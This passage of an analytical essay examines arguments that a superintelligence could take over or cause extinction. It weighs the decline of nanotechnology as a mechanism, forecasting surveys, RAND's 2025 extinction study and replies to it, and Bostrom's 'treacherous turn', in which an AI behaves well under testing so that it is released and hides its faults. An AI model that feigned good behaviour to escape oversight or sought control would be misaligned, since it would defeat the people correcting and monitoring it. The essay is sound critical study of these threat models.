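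The adjustment should be partial, since nobody has shown that molecular manufacturing is impossible, and it should differ from person to person. Christiano never relied on nanotechnology, so he has little to revise. Yudkowsky says he doesn't rely on it either, but he returned to it in 1999, 2006, 2013 and 2022, which makes it harder to believe that it was only one illustration among many.

### What happened to the forecasts

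Surveys give a rough idea of how closely people linked the dangers of nanotechnology and superintelligence. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause before 2100 was 19 percent, and they thought nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI were equally likely to cause it.

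Ten years later Tamay Besiroglu set up a series of similar questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts and gives more weight to forecasters with good records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* reports the results as of September 2023.

| Outcome by 2100 | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least a billion dead (2008 survey) | 10% from weapons, 1% from an accident | 5% |
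| Extinction (2008 survey) | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident | 5% |
| Population falls by at least 10% (Metaculus, 2023) | 0.02% | 6.16% |
| Population falls by at least 95% (Metaculus, 2023) | 0.01% | 3.39% |

The estimate for nanotechnology fell to almost zero, while the one for AI stayed in the same range. The Metaculus figure for near-extinction from AI had doubled since June 2022, when it was 1.56 percent. If these forecasters had feared AI mainly because it might build nanomachines, both estimates would probably have fallen.

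That inference is fairly weak, however, because the two groups were different people, and a forecaster who expected an AI to use nanomachines would probably have counted the deaths under AI. The low nanotechnology figure may mean only that people no longer expect humans to build such weapons first.

In 2008 the median chance that AI would kill at least a billion people was the same as the chance that it would kill everyone, as if any AI disaster on that scale would leave no survivors. By 2023 near-extinction made up only a little over half of the AI risk on Metaculus. Forecasts on another of Tamay's questions, in *Ragnarök Question Series*, have since put that share at 68 percent. Forecasters now take seriously AI disasters that most people survive, as one would expect if they were picturing something less lethal than a swarm of replicators.

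None of these numbers deserves much trust. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take theirs with "a grain of salt", and they left out people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant zero. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to collect points if it happens. The forecasts also aren't very consistent with each other. A later page in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gives a 2 percent chance that nanotechnology will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, more than ten times the share implied by the 2023 figures.

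Popular accounts have moved in the same direction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, a huge cyberattack on infrastructure and a dangerous concentration of power, but doesn't mention nanotechnology. It also collects estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, ranging from Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent to AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a loss of control. Dropping nanotechnology from the argument should lower estimates of sudden extinction much more than estimates of lost control, so a single number that covers both can't show whether anyone has changed their mind for that reason.

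### Can anyone test whether "some way exists"?

One successful takeover would prove the claim that a superintelligence has some way to gain control, but no list of failed proposed mechanisms could disprove it, because another mechanism might work.

Danaher found a similar difficulty in what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Critics had suggested testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that a hostile AI would behave well during the tests to be released. Danaher compares this to "sceptical theism", a reply to the argument that pointless suffering is evidence against God. The sceptical theist says God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so suffering that looks pointless may not be.

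The reply "it would find a way" can prove too much. If a superintelligence's options are beyond human judgment, nobody can be confident that it would fail, or that it would win within a week. Danaher cites a similar argument that sceptical theism undermines every other argument for God, since all of them rely on some claim about what God would or wouldn't do.

Danaher thought Bostrom's reasoning was either absurd, because it would have people wondering whether IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was already biding its time, or correct, in which case people should be even more worried than Bostrom and shut down AI research. Danaher used this dilemma to argue that the field needs to settle its "modal standards", meaning its standards for calling something possible or probable for a superintelligence. Suspicion of AIs seems less absurd now than in 2015. Axios reports recent examples of agents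 acting autonomously and maliciously, though it adds that experts generally don't think today's chatbots are plotting to end the world.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the complaint more bluntly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They aren't neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions only about future superintelligences and is therefore "functionally unfalsifiable". They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. They mostly target the conflict premise, but their complaint applies at least as well to the claim that "some way exists".

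One reader replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the behaviour in question may not appear until systems are very capable. That is a reasonable defence of reasoning ahead of the evidence, but it doesn't help much with the control premise, because how easily a mind can gain power over matter is an empirical question.

The claim that some way to take over exists is too broad to test, but people can still test narrower claims, such as that an AI could take over within five years, using existing laboratories, without the knowing help of more than a hundred people. Physics can sometimes rule out a whole class of designs, including ones nobody has thought of. Freitas's limit from waste heat, for example, applies to every replicator that gives off as much heat as he assumed. People can also measure how well current AIs hack, persuade, plan and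 run experiments. If AIs kept failing at these tasks as they became much more capable overall, that would count against the premise without disproving it.

### RAND's study of three known technologies

In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to test part of the claim. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They then tried to disprove it using three dangers that people already worry about, namely nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and set aside the question of whether it would want to.

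An event can be far worse than anything in history without causing human extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer calls pathogens a plausible extinction threat, while the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, says the team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely but "cannot rule out the possibility". The report calls deliberate climate change a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident and all would be immensely challenging to carry out.

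Vermeer also writes that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to maintain it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, but Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create one that had all four, perhaps by accident.

Yudkowsky also requires the last item on the list of a superintelligence. He usually proposed nanotechnology as the way to meet that requirement, but RAND didn't examine nanotechnology. Vermeer mentions it only as something the most extreme warnings rely on.

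The study also didn't estimate how likely an AI is to want extinction, or count the collapse of civilisation as disproving its hypothesis. It looked at each danger mainly on its own, although it acknowledges that a capable enemy "might choose to employ multiple methods together". The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend. A threat could be serious without being conclusive, so even clear support for the hypothesis would not have shown that the risk is small.

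The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, answered a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three fields. It argued that the team was guessing what a much smarter mind would do when it picked three and found them difficult. A commenter replied that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and asked why the Observatory hadn't offered a counterexample. The commenter was right that a counterexample would have been the natural response, because RAND's hypothesis was about whether anyone can describe such a scenario.

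The Observatory's better objection was that taking over requires far less than killing everyone. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which by its figures killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and led the country to surrender. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

The commenter called this moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. Both have a point. RAND answered the question it asked, but even if AI probably couldn't kill everyone, it doesn't follow that AI probably couldn't take over. The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks, because an invading army backed the bombers, and the occupation ended five years later with help from abroad. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, and to keep control permanently it would have to avoid losing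 it as the Germans did.

### What changes without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky's one-week takeover scenario is weakened the most, because none of the other routes is both as fast and as easy to hide. An abrupt coup remains possible, but one with robots or automated weapons can happen only after people have spent years building them and putting AIs in charge.

People would therefore get a long warning that an AI was gaining the physical means to cause harm, but they might get very little warning that it intended to. A factory full of robots looks the same whether or not the AI that runs it is loyal, and if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, the AI's good behaviour up to that point wouldn't show that it is loyal.

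This affects a central safety dispute over whether engineers get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they do, because before some point the AI is too weak to kill everyone and after that point it would succeed if it tried. Barnett and colleagues reply that most technologies develop gradually and that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through the same middle range, where people will be able to see problems and fix them. They point out that developers made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and correcting them.

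Barnett and colleagues' argument is much stronger if nanofactories are impossible. A machine that could give an AI overwhelming power within days would let it skip most of the middle range of power. If the AI has to gain power through factories, money and people, it has to pass through that range at roughly the pace of industry. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that speed doesn't matter. They write that if people tried to enslave unfriendly dragons, the dragons would turn on them once grown, however slowly they grew. That is true if people learn nothing about AI in the meantime, but Barnett and colleagues' argument relies on people learning. Fixing the faults that users notice is progress, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has learned to hide its faults.

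The mechanism also affects which policies could work. If a superintelligence could make everything it needed from a few vials of protein, governments could do almost nothing useful once it existed. They would have to prevent anyone from building it, or hope that a friendly AI arrived first. If it needs chips, precision gears, power stations and cooperative workers, governments can monitor and restrict those things. They can also screen orders for synthetic DNA, keep AIs away from weapons, require a way to shut systems down, and investigate when an agent does something it shouldn't. None of these measures is certain to stop a superintelligence, but each adds an obstacle it must get past unnoticed.

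Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the chemicals that heat the planet most, better monitoring for pandemics, and more research on AI safety. Most of these would be worth doing even if AI posed no threat. He rejects stopping AI development, arguing that people care about its benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. That is a judgment about how much risk to accept, which the team's findings about the three technologies don't settle.

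Someone who accepts those findings could still want a pause. The case for an immediate pause is strongest if the first clear sign of trouble would come too late for anyone to respond. That is less likely without nanotechnology, which makes it more reasonable to continue developing AI for now and stop if the evidence of danger grows. But governments would then have to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop, and be able to act on it while companies and rival countries were pressing ahead.
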